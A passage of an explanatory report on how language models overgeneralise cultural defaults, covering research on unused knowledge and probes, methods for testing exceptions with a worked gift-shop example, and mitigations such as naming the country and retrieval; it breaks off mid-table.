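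The taarof and taboo studies suggest that models often have knowledge they don't use. GPT-4o handled taarof much better in Persian than in English, and models pointed out far more taboos when given short, direct questions than when given longer requests. Other researchers have measured such gaps more systematically or looked for the missing distinction in models' internal activity.

### What a cue can bring out

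When someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers "orange". When the question specifies Japan, it answers "green", the usual colour there. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of difference in seven models. Their questions had two options, one of them American, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". They calculated

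gap = accuracy in English with a cue − accuracy in the local language without one,

where the cue is a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for a small Aya model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, with a fall from 35 to 22 points between two sizes of Gemma 2 and from 37 to 20 between two sizes of Llama 3.1. Even a single local word at the start of the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, made the gap much smaller.

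The cue "I live in Turkey" contains no information about Turkish customs, so a model that answers correctly after reading it must have had some relevant knowledge already. But the cue also identifies the country the question is about, and sometimes the country nearly determines the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cue raised the share of local answers from 43% to 100% on questions about cities, but only from 75% to 86% on CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about cultural knowledge. Without a cue, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions, which seems reasonable when the location is unspecified.

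The cue also had a cost. When the models wrote stories, the cued versions were more alike and more stereotyped.

### Facts that models store but cannot recall

These models all date from 2024 or earlier. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played their first gig. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the fact and having it either continue the text or answer a question. They tested whether it could recall the fact without the passage by asking it four questions. For the Oasis fact, two were about the venue and two about the band.

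GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The best models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. A fact that is rare in the training text may therefore be hard to recall even when a large model has learned it.

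The criteria make the gap look larger, because a model needed to succeed at only one of two tasks to pass the storage test but on all four questions to pass the recall test. Wikipedia is also a favourable case, since developers are likely to include it in training data. A family custom that few people have written down may be absent from the model.

### How a probe works

Behavioural tests can miss knowledge that a model has if nobody finds the right prompt. Researchers can instead look for the information in the model's internal activity, using a simple classifier called a probe.

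As a model reads a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or part of a word. To build a probe for culture, researchers give the model sentences about figures whose culture they already know, and record the hidden states at one layer. They then train the probe to calculate a score for each culture c,

score(c) = w_c · h + b_c,

where h is the hidden state, w_c is a list of weights and b_c is a constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results. It picks the culture with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe, not the model. Finally, the researchers test the probe on figures that it did not see in training.

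A probe's success shows that the hidden states contain information that predicts culture, but this information may be trivial. For example, anyone who has seen a few Finnish names could guess from its ending that "Väinämöinen" is one. For this reason, *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) cites earlier advice to compare probes with simple baselines and control tasks.

### Mythological figures in 18 models

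In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) applied probes to 18 open models. They took 27 roles, such as the sun god and the thief of fire, from an index of folk tales and listed a figure for each role in ten cultures, including Greek, Norse, Finnish and Mesopotamian.

The probes read hidden states from sentences that gave a figure's name and role but not its culture. At each model's best layer, they identified the right culture 61% to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier given only the spelling of the names scored 60%. Seventeen of the 18 probes clearly beat this baseline, though some by only a few points.

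The models also had to name figures themselves, such as the sun god in Finnish mythology, and were right only 9% to 43% of the time. In a multiple-choice version, they chose among the ten cultures' figures for the same role. The table shows the results in per cent for a smaller and a larger model from each of three families.

| Model | Probe identifies culture | Model chooses right name | Model produces right name |
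|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83 | 60 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 74 | 25 |
| Phi-4-mini | 83 | 52 | 20 |
| Phi-4 | 86 | 86 | 31 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61 | 41 | 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69 | 95 | 43 |
| Average of all 18 | 79 | 67 | 26 |

Larger models were better at producing names, and their accuracy came closer to the probe's, but a gap remained in every model family. Among the Llama models, it fell only from 70 percentage points in the smallest, with 1.2 billion weights, to 63 in the largest, with 8 billion.

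Chelombitko and colleagues also compared the two results for each figure. On average, the probe identified the culture but the model gave a wrong name in 65% of cases, and both failed in 18%. The 65% is probably too high, because these shares leave only 17% of cases with a right name, while the average in the table is 26%. The table's averages still imply at least 53%, since the probe was right in 79% of cases and the model in 26%.

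The researchers conclude that the models represent the cultural distinction internally but lose it when generating text. They therefore recommend improving how models produce output, for example by giving them retrieved texts or training them on cultural questions, rather than continuing pretraining on texts from neglected cultures.

### Is recognising a culture the same as knowing its myths?

The probe had an easier task than the model, because it was given the name that the model had to produce. Many people could guess that Väinämöinen is Finnish without being able to say who steals fire in Finnish myths. A model in the same position represents the distinction between cultures but lacks the fact it needs, so better use of the information it has would not help.

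The multiple-choice test does not rule this out, since a model could pick the only Finnish-looking name without having learned anything about the role. But the test does show that a probe can also underestimate a model. Gemma 4 31B chose the right figure 95% of the time, while the probe identified the culture in only 69% of cases.

The wrong answers mostly don't look like overgeneralisation either. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. That looks more like guessing than falling back on Greek mythology, which should have produced repeated names like Zeus. The best evidence of a Greek default comes from the multiple-choice questions about Rome, where 49% of errors were the Greek figure for the same role. This may be partly an artefact, because the list gives Deucalion and Prometheus for both Greece and Rome.

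Comparing languages gives better evidence that models have knowledge they don't use. The researchers repeated the questions in a modern language associated with each culture, such as Finnish or Hindi. The average rose from 26% to 34% when an answer counted as right if the model succeeded in either English or the other language. Adding more wordings in English alone helped less. The models must therefore have stored some names that they could produce in only one of the two languages. They might have recalled more names with extended reasoning, which the test didn't use.

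A fairer comparison would use the same answers for the probe and the model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this with about 1,700 questions on facts such as who wrote a book or married a particular person. For each question, they measured

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

They calculated K once with scores from a probe and once with scores from the model's observable output, such as the probability it gave to each answer. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the probe's K was on average 40% higher in relative terms, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

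For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to add that answer to the list of candidates themselves, so a developer could not recover it just by sampling more answers and letting the probe choose.

### Why readable information can go unused

Probes measure whether information is available, not whether the model uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) emphasises. For example, to choose between "is" and "are", a model has to track whether the subject is singular or plural. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that, during training, the hidden states of Pythia 6.9B contained this information before the model's output reflected it.

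This happens because a probe learns whichever combination of numbers best separates singular from plural, while the model's output depends on a different, fixed combination. Until training aligns the two, the information is present but has little effect on the verb. The same could happen with a cultural distinction, especially if a model's internal states favour English words.

### Cultures that a model knows little about

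*Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) studied cultural knowledge with CultureScope, a method that has a model describe its own hidden states. The model answers a question, such as which holiday spot is most popular with Greeks. The researchers then insert the hidden state from the answer into a second prompt, and the model lists related items. In their example, the items for Greece include Crete and Mount Olympus, but also Istanbul.

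To find out how far the model blurs cultures together, they first measure how distinctive each item is for each culture:

x = (g − e)² / e if g > e, and 0 otherwise.

Here g is how often the item appears for that culture, and e is how often it would appear if the model did not associate it with any culture. The flattening score from culture A to culture B is the sum of A's values of x for all items that are also distinctive of B.

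Suppose a model lists 100 items for each of 14 cultures, and one festival appears 20 times for China, 8 times for South Korea and never for the others. Then e is 28/14 = 2, and x is 162 for China and 18 for South Korea. The festival adds 162 to the score from China to South Korea but only 18 to the score from South Korea to China.

In Llama 3.1, the link from China to South Korea was strong. This need not be a mistake, because neighbouring countries do share customs. Links involving Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia were generally weak. Yu and colleagues think this is probably because the model knows too little about these cultures to confuse them much with others, not because it treats them fairly. They think it needs more knowledge as well as less bias. The score also tends to be low for a culture with few items, because it is a sum.

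The models' answers only partly support this explanation. In multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 was right 43% of the time overall and 39% of the time for low-resource cultures, those whose main language has little digital text. When one wrong option came from a neighbouring culture, the model chose it more often than the other wrong options overall (20% against 18%), but less often for low-resource cultures (19% against 21%). When one wrong option came from a better-documented culture, the model chose it more often than the others both overall (19% against 18%) and for low-resource cultures (21% against 19%).

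Both studies could be right about what models know, because a model may recognise that a name is Ukrainian and still know very little about Ukraine. CultureScope's three models, with about 8 billion weights each, are too few and too small to show where larger models have such gaps.

### Which interventions would settle it?

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes. Chelombitko and colleagues tried this by swapping hidden states between prompts about different cultures. The swap often changed which culture's figure the model preferred, particularly in the last quarter of the layers. But a whole hidden state also contains information about the rest of the request, so the experiment does not show that the model used the specific information the probe detected.

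*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) tested whether Gemma 2 9B uses cultural associations when making decisions. When asked directly which identity is associated with a cultural item, the model picked the related one 89% of the time. It did so only 26% of the time when it had to make a decision, such as whether a Chinese person or an equally experienced white American should speak about Feng Shui at a festival, or whether either could be chosen.

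In each of eight models, two or three attention heads, components that pass information between words, linked the item to the identity. Blocking these links weakened the effect of the related identity on the decision by 9% to 23%, while blocking random heads in the same layers did almost nothing. Strengthening the links raised the share of decisions for the related identity by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The heads therefore carry some of the knowledge into the decision, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

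The gap is not necessarily a fault. If both presenters are equally experienced, "either" is a defensible answer, and a model that has learned the association may be right not to use it. Floro and Benedetto leave open whether models should differentiate in such cases.

Everyday customs with a clearer right answer would make a better test. In the Tehran taxi case, researchers could look for the internal activity that separates ritual offers from real ones. They would remove it where the model correctly declines the free ride and strengthen it where the model wrongly accepts. If removing it caused mistakes and strengthening it corrected them, while equally large random changes did neither, the distinction would be present and usable. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have changed the wrong activity.

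Researchers could also train a model to apply customs from one group of countries, without mentioning Iran, and then test it on taarof. If it began to decline the ride but still accepted sincere offers, it must have known about taarof already. If only an explanation of taarof helped, the knowledge was probably absent.

Researchers also need to check the tests on a case where the answer is known. They could train two small models on the same text, but remove every mention of a particular custom from one model's copy. If a probe appears to find the custom in both models, it must be detecting something else, such as the spelling of names.

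## How can overgeneralisation be detected?

One wrong answer is rarely enough to show that a model overgeneralises. The model may never have learned about the exception, the question may have been unclear, or the scorer may have marked a good answer wrong. To help tell these explanations apart, the tester names the pattern and its exceptions, writes matched questions with people who know the case, scores the usual cases and the exceptions separately, checks whether the wrong answers match the default answer, and asks the model directly whether it knows the exception.

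Suppose an online shop delivers gifts abroad and uses a language model to take orders by chat. The customer's choice is nearly always fine, and the model only has to confirm the order. But some gifts have an unwelcome meaning in the country they are sent to. A dozen roses is an ordinary thank-you present in Bristol, but Ukrainians bring even numbers of flowers to funerals and give odd numbers as presents.

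### Writing the questions

In this example, the class is gift orders, the pattern is that the chosen gift is suitable, and the default answer is to confirm the order without comment. The right answer for twelve roses to Kyiv would mention the custom and offer eleven or thirteen. The shop should write all this down before it tests the model. Otherwise it is easy to find, after any mistake, some pattern the model might have been following.

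The questions form minimal pairs, which differ in one detail that changes the right answer. One customer orders twelve roses for a former landlady in Bristol, and another sends the same message with "Kyiv" instead of "Bristol". A model misses the exception if it confirms both orders, and would give many needless warnings if it warned both customers. XSTest tests for over-refusal in a similar way, with safe and unsafe prompts about "killing". The hidden-taboo requests had no harmless counterparts.

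According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), Marvin and Linzen introduced minimal pairs as a systematic test of language models in 2018, using sentences that tested grammatical agreement. BLiMP, a later benchmark for English, has 67,000 pairs.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) is a good example of how to establish the right answers. Its 1,444 sentence pairs include some that test the vocative, a form that Ukrainian nouns take when a speaker addresses someone. For example, the name Oleh becomes "Olezhe" in "Olezhe, come in". Each vocative pair contrasts this form with the nominative, the dictionary form. The researchers used the official spelling rules and published handbooks to decide which sentence was correct, and left out points on which the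 handbooks disagreed.

Two native speakers then judged 368 of the pairs without seeing the answers, and agreed with each other on 98.1%. Both rejected the official answer for four pairs, all of which contrasted two similar words for "probably", so the researchers removed every pair of that type. Both raters had co-written the paper, so outside raters would have been a stronger check.

Customs have no official rules, and people can disagree about them. In *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026), five people in each of 12 countries read short dialogues and decided whether the AI had shown behaviour such as implicit stereotyping. The dialogues tested 11 questions about what counts as such behaviour. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one question, and for four questions the majorities in some countries gave opposite answers. Majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines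 and Nigeria labelled some replies as stereotyping when majorities in other countries saw only partial stereotyping or none.

Some of this disagreement may come from the texts, because a model rewrote each dialogue to suit the country. Five people are also too few to represent a nation. But the results are a good reason for the shop to ask Ukrainians about Ukrainian orders and to set aside gifts on which they disagree.

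### Why one score is not enough

Suppose the shop tests its model on 4,000 orders, of which 200, or 5%, are exceptions. The model handles 96% of the usual orders correctly and 71% of the exceptions. Its overall score is

0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 71 = 94.75%.

The overall score looks excellent, but a program that confirmed every order would score 95%, getting all the usual orders right and all the exceptions wrong. Improving the model's accuracy on exceptions from 71% to 91% would raise the overall score by only one point.

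With separate scores, the shop can also estimate how well the model would do for other customers. If a Ukrainian community group started using the shop and a third of the group's orders were exceptions, the model would be right about 88% of the time.

The score for exceptions is less certain because there are fewer of them. For a proportion p measured on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

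1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.71 and n = 200, this gives 0.063, or about 6 percentage points, so the model's real accuracy on such orders is plausibly between 65% and 77%. With 50 exceptions, the margin would be about 13 points. The formula is also valid only if the questions are independent. Two hundred orders for twelve roses to Kyiv would mostly test whether the model handles one custom, so the shop needs a variety of gifts and places.

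Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions takes less data. Suppose a new version handles 23 exceptions that the old one missed, but misses 9 that the old one handled. Accuracy rises from 71% to 78%, and the two margins overlap, which might suggest that the change is just noise. McNemar's test, which Babarytskyi and colleagues use for such comparisons, ignores the questions on which both versions did equally well. If b and c are the numbers of questions that only one version got right, the test calculates

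χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|23 − 9| − 1)² / 32 ≈ 5.3.

If the versions were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

### Did the model know about the exception?

The old version got 58 of the 200 exceptions wrong. Suppose it confirmed 50 of these orders without comment and made different mistakes on the other 8, such as warning that roses are unlucky when the problem was the number of roses. Only those 50 errors follow the pattern, so only they can be overgeneralisations. In the study of mythological figures, by contrast, wrong answers varied so much that the models seemed to be guessing.

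When a test offers only two answers, every error on an exception is a choice of the default, even if the model is guessing, so the tester has to compare the score with chance. The 19 models in the Ukrainian study preferred the correct vocative, the form used when calling someone, in only 15.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They scored 95.1% on subject–verb agreement, which served as a control. The low vocative score means that the models systematically preferred the dictionary form, which is right for a name in many other sentences but wrong when calling someone.

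Part of the effect comes from word length, since vocative forms are slightly longer and longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities. Correcting for length raised the score to 32.3%, still well below chance. One model with additional training on Ukrainian reached 95.0% on the corrected measure, so a model can do well on the test. These were small open models, mostly from older families, and larger current ones may do better.

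However, the model may confirm the twelve roses because it has never come across the Ukrainian custom. To check, the shop has to ask about the custom directly, in a separate conversation: "What should I know about the number of flowers in a bouquet for someone in Ukraine?"

Suppose the model explains the relevant custom correctly for 38 of the 50 orders it wrongly confirmed. These 38, or 19% of all the exceptions, are the clearest overgeneralisations, because the model could recall the custom and the order named the city, but it still gave the default answer. In the other 12 cases the model seems not to know the custom, although a different wording, another language or a probe might reveal that it does.

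A yes-or-no question would be a worse check. If the shop asked "Is it a problem to give twelve roses in Ukraine?" and similar questions about other customs, a model that guessed would be right about half the time. The wording also suggests that there is a problem, so the model may say yes just to agree. Asking the same question about Bristol, where twelve roses are a normal gift, would show whether it is doing this.

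Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness, because a model may favour one letter regardless of the answers. Babarytskyi and colleagues also asked the models which of two sentences, A or B, was correct, then repeated the question with the sentences swapped. Ten of the 19 models gave the same letter both times for more than 95% of the pairs. One model had the third-highest accuracy on these questions but chose the same sentence both times for fewer than one pair in five, so its score mostly reflected its preference for a letter. The problem affected base models of every size in the study and the smallest assistants. Asking each question in both orders would reveal it in any model.

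Researchers who study how models reason about other people's thoughts have given the difference between knowing and using a formal definition. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares direct questions about what a character believes with questions about what that character will do:

gap = accuracy on direct questions − accuracy on applied questions.

A gap near zero can mean that a model is good at both knowing and applying customs or bad at both, so the paper also reports the two accuracies. The shop should also compare the answers order by order, because the average gap would still be zero if a model knew half the customs and correctly applied only the other half by lucky guessing.

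The tester can also give the model the missing fact. *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on Korean questions at three levels, which differed in how much the model had to do to apply what it knew. When given the necessary knowledge, seven of the models reached 83.3% to 100% accuracy at the second level. Accuracy at the third level was lower, at 62.7% to 94.3%, and adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised it by another 2.9 to 15.3 points.

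If the shop's model confirms the twelve roses even when its instructions explain the Ukrainian custom, missing information can't be the reason. If the instructions do correct the error, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not have learned the custom, or it may have learned it but needed a reminder that it was relevant.

### Errors that only a local reader would notice

Researchers ask people from the place in question to read a model's answers and mark what seems wrong. They rely on readers because nobody can list in advance every exception that might arise in a story or a page of advice, whereas the shop already knows which orders are exceptions.

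*JuICE* (2026) collected cultural and linguistic errors from 1,050 answers by three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. The models wrote stories, suggested ideas and gave practical advice for settings in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers and two model judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, independently marked the errors in each answer. Native speakers then checked the marks, and an error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 errors.

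About 60% of the errors were thin errors, meaning checkable mistakes of fact or grammar, together with a few errors of pure logic. For example, one answer gave the Indonesian for soy milk as "kacang kedelai", which means soya bean. The other 40% were thick errors, which concern connotation, fit, tone or missing context. In one story set in Bangladesh, a character goes to a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story, set in Indonesia, describes the scent of jasmine as pleasant and peaceful, but many Indonesians associate it with funerals and spirits.

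Neither story has to contain a false statement, since Bangladesh has coffee shops and jasmine does smell sweet. Both errors can still be overgeneralisations, because the model has used a setting or an association that would suit most stories in its training text. The dataset has a narrower category, specificity errors, for text that draws the boundaries of a cultural concept wrongly. One answer about Indonesian students equated "religious activities" with "pengajian" (Islamic study), although Indonesia officially recognises six religions. The category also includes statements that are too narrow, so not every specificity error is an overgeneralisation.

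Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, compared with 39.1% of those Gemini found and 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found, so people seem to have been relatively more sensitive to them. But most of the 44 native speakers were young, many came from universities, and 13 of the 14 from Bangladesh were men. Older or rural readers might have objected to different things. Readers also can't tell from a mistake whether the model overgeneralised or lacked the relevant knowledge, so the shop would still need direct questions to find out.

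### Can a model do the marking?

Paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive, so developers often use a model judge. *JuICE* tested ten models as judges. It measured precision, the share of a judge's marks that matched an error in the dataset, and recall, the share of errors in the dataset that the judge found. The main score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

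F1 is 1 for a perfect judge and falls sharply if either precision or recall is low, so a judge can't score well by marking everything or by marking only the most obvious error. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.55, for an F1 of 0.51. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 was more selective, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.36, for an F1 of 0.44.

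A judge's mark needed only a modest overlap with the right passage to count, so small differences in which words were marked do not fully explain the low scores. Precision may be understated because the dataset does not contain every error, and some unmatched marks may have been justified. Recall may be overstated for models related to the two that helped to find the errors. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found.

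The six best judges found 36% to 72% of ordinary language mistakes, but only 28% to 47% of specificity errors and 19% to 31% of cases where important cultural context was missing. A developer who used one of them to check the Bangladeshi story might correct its grammar but not its coffee shop setting.

Explaining the task in more detail helped a little. Giving one judge, Gemma 4 31B, definitions and examples of each error category raised its recall by 4.5 points for thin errors and 6.8 points for thick ones, but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so its F1 barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.44. When the examples covered only thin errors, its recall fell in four of the five thick categories. Similar guidance raised recall for two Gemini models but slightly lowered their F1. Such guidance is therefore most useful when people check the judge's marks and discard the false alarms.

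Automatic fact-checking did worse than the leading judges. The researchers had a model extract cultural claims from each answer and look for evidence, which gave an F1 of 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. In one answer, the program correctly confirmed that "han" is a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow. But checking the definition could not reveal that the answer used the word much more narrowly than Koreans do, as though it were specifically about mourning the dead.

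Model judges can also overrate the cultural accuracy of fluent answers. Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with their one human grader on 1,238 answers about Igbo culture. The two gave identical scores for language quality 90.9% of the time, but their agreement on cultural accuracy was poor (below 0.115 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the model's scores were too high. A judge like this might pass a fluent answer with an invented meaning for the kola nut, though Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model.

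When a judge model disagrees with people, it isn't always clear that the model is wrong. Ayad and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash as their judge, and it matched the local majority 67.7% of the time. The judges they tried agreed most with people in countries where people agreed most with each other.

### When names pass for understanding

A model may seem to know France because it writes about a Monsieur Léon eating a croissant, even if the rest of the story could take place in Ohio. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such details account for apparent cultural differences. They collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, including stories and news articles about people in 18 occupations.

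A model then picked out cultural markers, such as place names, dishes and festivals, and rated how strongly each belonged to an English-, French- or Chinese-speaking context. On average, the markers fitted the language of the text best in every setting. This average does not by itself show that the models had adapted their stories to the culture.

The researchers then trained a classifier to identify which language a marker came from. It was 99.1% accurate on the original markers. Accuracy fell to 72.1% when they translated the markers into English, and to 55.8% when they also replaced names with a neutral placeholder. Random guessing would give 33.3%. Much of the apparent difference between cultures therefore came from wording and names.

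The 55.8% is well above chance, so some cultural signal remained after the names were removed. Removing names may also have removed real cultural content, since a festival or an institution can matter to a story for more than its name. Only 6.6% of the stories and articles contained any markers that the researchers could analyse. The audit therefore shows that a French name is weak evidence that a model understood France, but not that the models misunderstood France or China.

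A control that works in one language may fail in another. In one test, a classifier had to tell from a story whether the main character was male or female. Deleting names and words such as "she" made the task much harder in English and Chinese but made little difference in French, where adjectives and other words also change with gender.

The gift shop could make a similar mistake. If it tested only pairs that contrast Bristol with Kyiv, a model that warns about every order to Ukraine would pass without having learned anything about even numbers. The shop therefore also needs pairs in which eleven and twelve roses both go to Kyiv. Only a model that responds to both the number and the city would get all of these orders right.

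The wording of multiple-choice options can also mislead a tester. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the options and found that models changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. One small model correctly chose "They slow down" over "They speed up", but switched to the wrong answer when the options became "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases". Its first answer seems to have depended on a familiar phrase.

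### Local questions and harder questions

Many tests in other languages began as English tests, so they may miss exceptions their original writers never thought of. For *JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), native speakers instead wrote Japanese dialogues about local stereotypes. In one, a user says that a white exchange student is joining their class and asks what to say first. The biased reply suggests a greeting in English, on the assumption that a white student speaks English, and the unbiased reply suggests one in Japanese.

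On one test, nine Japanese-language models chose the unbiased reply only 13% to 33% of the time. Japanese speakers chose it 91% of the time, so the right answers were usually clear to people. The same models typically scored between just over 50% and more than 80% on three existing tests that researchers had adapted from English.

But the local questions were also deliberately difficult. The writers tested each dialogue on GPT-4o, revised it up to three times if the model chose the unbiased reply, and discarded it if the model still did so, so the final set contains only the 152 dialogues that GPT-4o answered incorrectly. Small edits to dialogues that GPT-4o had first answered correctly also lowered other models' accuracy. The gap between the tests therefore combines the effect of local content with the effect of selecting hard questions, and these scores are not enough to separate the two.

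A fairer comparison would include local dialogues that their writers had not tried on any model. When the M-GATE researchers took that approach with grammar, models scored far higher. The Japanese results still support the narrower conclusion that a good score on a translated test does not guarantee that a model avoids local stereotypes.

### Leaked questions and strict scorers

A model can also score well because its developers trained it on the test questions. In the SemEval-2026 competition on everyday customs, some systems got perfect scores on older questions about China, and scores were nearly perfect for Ethiopia and Algeria. These questions had been public since 2024. Ousidhoum and colleagues think that Gemini and GPT-5 may have been trained on them, though they have no proof.

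If a leaked test includes the exceptions, a model can memorise them and appear not to overgeneralise. A tester can guard against this by keeping some questions private and writing new pairs with the same structure. If the model warns against sending twelve roses to Kyiv but not against sending ten tulips to Lviv, it may have memorised the question rather than learned the custom.

The scorer in the same competition underrated a system. It marked short answers by reducing words to a basic form and looking for an exact match with an answer given by local people. This works badly for a language such as Persian, in which one word can take many forms. When one team had people check its Persian answers, they rated the system 18 percentage points higher than the scorer had.

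The organisers had a reason to score strictly. A scorer that compared meanings might accept "bread" when the local answer was "croissant", and so hide the broad answers that a cultural test should catch. The best remedy is probably to have native speakers check a sample of the rejected answers.

Technical limits can also make a model look ignorant. Uzor and colleagues allowed GPT-OSS 20B only 300 tokens (short pieces of text) for each multiple-choice question, and it often used them all on reasoning. As a result, 60.5% of its replies were empty and counted as wrong. When the model answered, it was right 97.0% of the time.

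People can misread a correct score. In the NormAd test, models judge whether behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a certain country, answering "yes", "no" or "neither". *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) found that when the models knew only the country, they lost accuracy mostly on stories whose correct answer was "neither" because the local rule did not apply. They could still judge better than chance whether behaviour followed a rule that did apply. Their low overall score therefore came more from failing to recognise when a rule was relevant than from not knowing what people find acceptable. Separate scores for the three answers would have shown this.

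### What each method can and cannot show

| Method | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs with separate scores | Whether a detail changes the answer when it should | Why the model missed the detail |
| Comparing errors with the default answer | Whether errors follow the usual pattern | Whether the model knew the exception |
| Asking about the exception directly | That the model can recall it | That the knowledge is absent, if the model fails |
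| Supplying the fact | That ignorance is not the cause, if the error remains | Whether the fact was absent or just unused, if the error disappears |
| Native readers | Unexpected errors, including wrong tone and connotation | What the model knew, or whether other local people would agree |
| Model judges | Many errors of fact and grammar, at low cost | That an answer has no cultural errors |
| Translating text and removing names | How far an apparent cultural difference depends on wording | Whether the remaining difference reflects understanding |
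| Probes | That a model's internal activity contains the relevant information | That the model uses this information |

None of these methods shows how often customers will meet the problem. To find that out, the shop would need people from each destination to check a random sample of real orders. If 1 order in 1,000 were an exception, a sample of 4,000 would contain only about four, far too few to measure the model's accuracy on exceptions. The shop therefore needs the random sample to estimate how common exceptions are, and the 200 cases it wrote on purpose to find out how well the model handles them.

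## What reduces overgeneralisation, and at what cost?

If the gift shop finds that its model confirms orders for twelve roses to Kyiv, the shop can rewrite the model's instructions within an hour. It could also have the model look up local customs, adjust the model's internal activity while the model writes, or train it further. These three options take more work and change more of the model's behaviour, and all of them can cause new errors.

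### Naming the country

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024) tested how much a single sentence of context helps. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, answered ten survey questions about values, such as whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. They answered once as "an average human being" and once as an average human being "born in" and "living in" a particular country.

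The researchers turned each set of answers into a point on a map. One axis runs from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. The distance between a model and a country's population is

d = √((x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²),

where m stands for the model and c for the country.

Naming the country brought GPT-4o's answers closer, on average, to those of people from that country. The average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57 across 107 countries and territories, and for Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the distance did not fall for 29% of countries, and for some it rose sharply. GPT-4o's usual answers were already close to those of Finns, at a distance of 0.20, and telling it to answer as a Finn raised the distance to 2.43. For Switzerland, the distance rose from 0.45 to 2.48. The model may have exaggerated whatever it associates with Finland and Switzerland,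 though the study did not test this.

Wedgwood and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in newer models. When GPT-5.4 was asked to predict how someone from a named country would answer, its distance from the real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.114 for three Arabic-speaking countries but by only 0.010 for Great Britain. Qwen3-235B became slightly worse for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. The researchers suggest that models handle large contrasts between countries better than fine distinctions. GPT-5.4 adjusted well on religion, for instance, but missed how much people in China trust their institutions.

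A country's name is therefore most useful when the model's default is far from right. Adding it would not help the gift shop, because the order already includes "Kyiv". The shop might do better to ask the model separately, for every order, whether the gift could cause offence at its destination. In the taboo study, models detected far more problems in short questions about the act itself than in longer requests. The shop would have to pay for a second answer each time and would probably get more false alarms.

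### Looking up the custom

Unlike a better question, retrieval can help when the model has never learned the custom. It searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Many teams in the SemEval-2026 competition on everyday customs used it.

The search has to find passages about the right place as well as the right subject. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026) describes a system that ranks passages by

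score = (0.4k + 0.6m) × (1 + b),

where k measures shared keywords, m measures similarity of meaning, and b is 0.3 if the passage mentions the region and 0 otherwise. Suppose a general article on flower etiquette scores 0.70 before the bonus and one that mentions Ukraine scores 0.60. The bonus raises the Ukrainian article to 0.78, so it comes first. An article on Ukraine's flower exports would get the same bonus, however, although it might not mention funerals.

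The winning system for short answers identified the region and subject of each question, retrieved passages about that region and gave them to GPT-5.2-chat. Its average score only matched the older GPT-4.1's, which the organisers had run without retrieval. The table compares both with a system that used debate, described below. The scores are percentages for answers in the local language, but the average also includes questions in English.

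| Place and language | GPT-4.1 alone | Retrieval | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador, Spanish | 53.2 | 69.8 | 51.4 |
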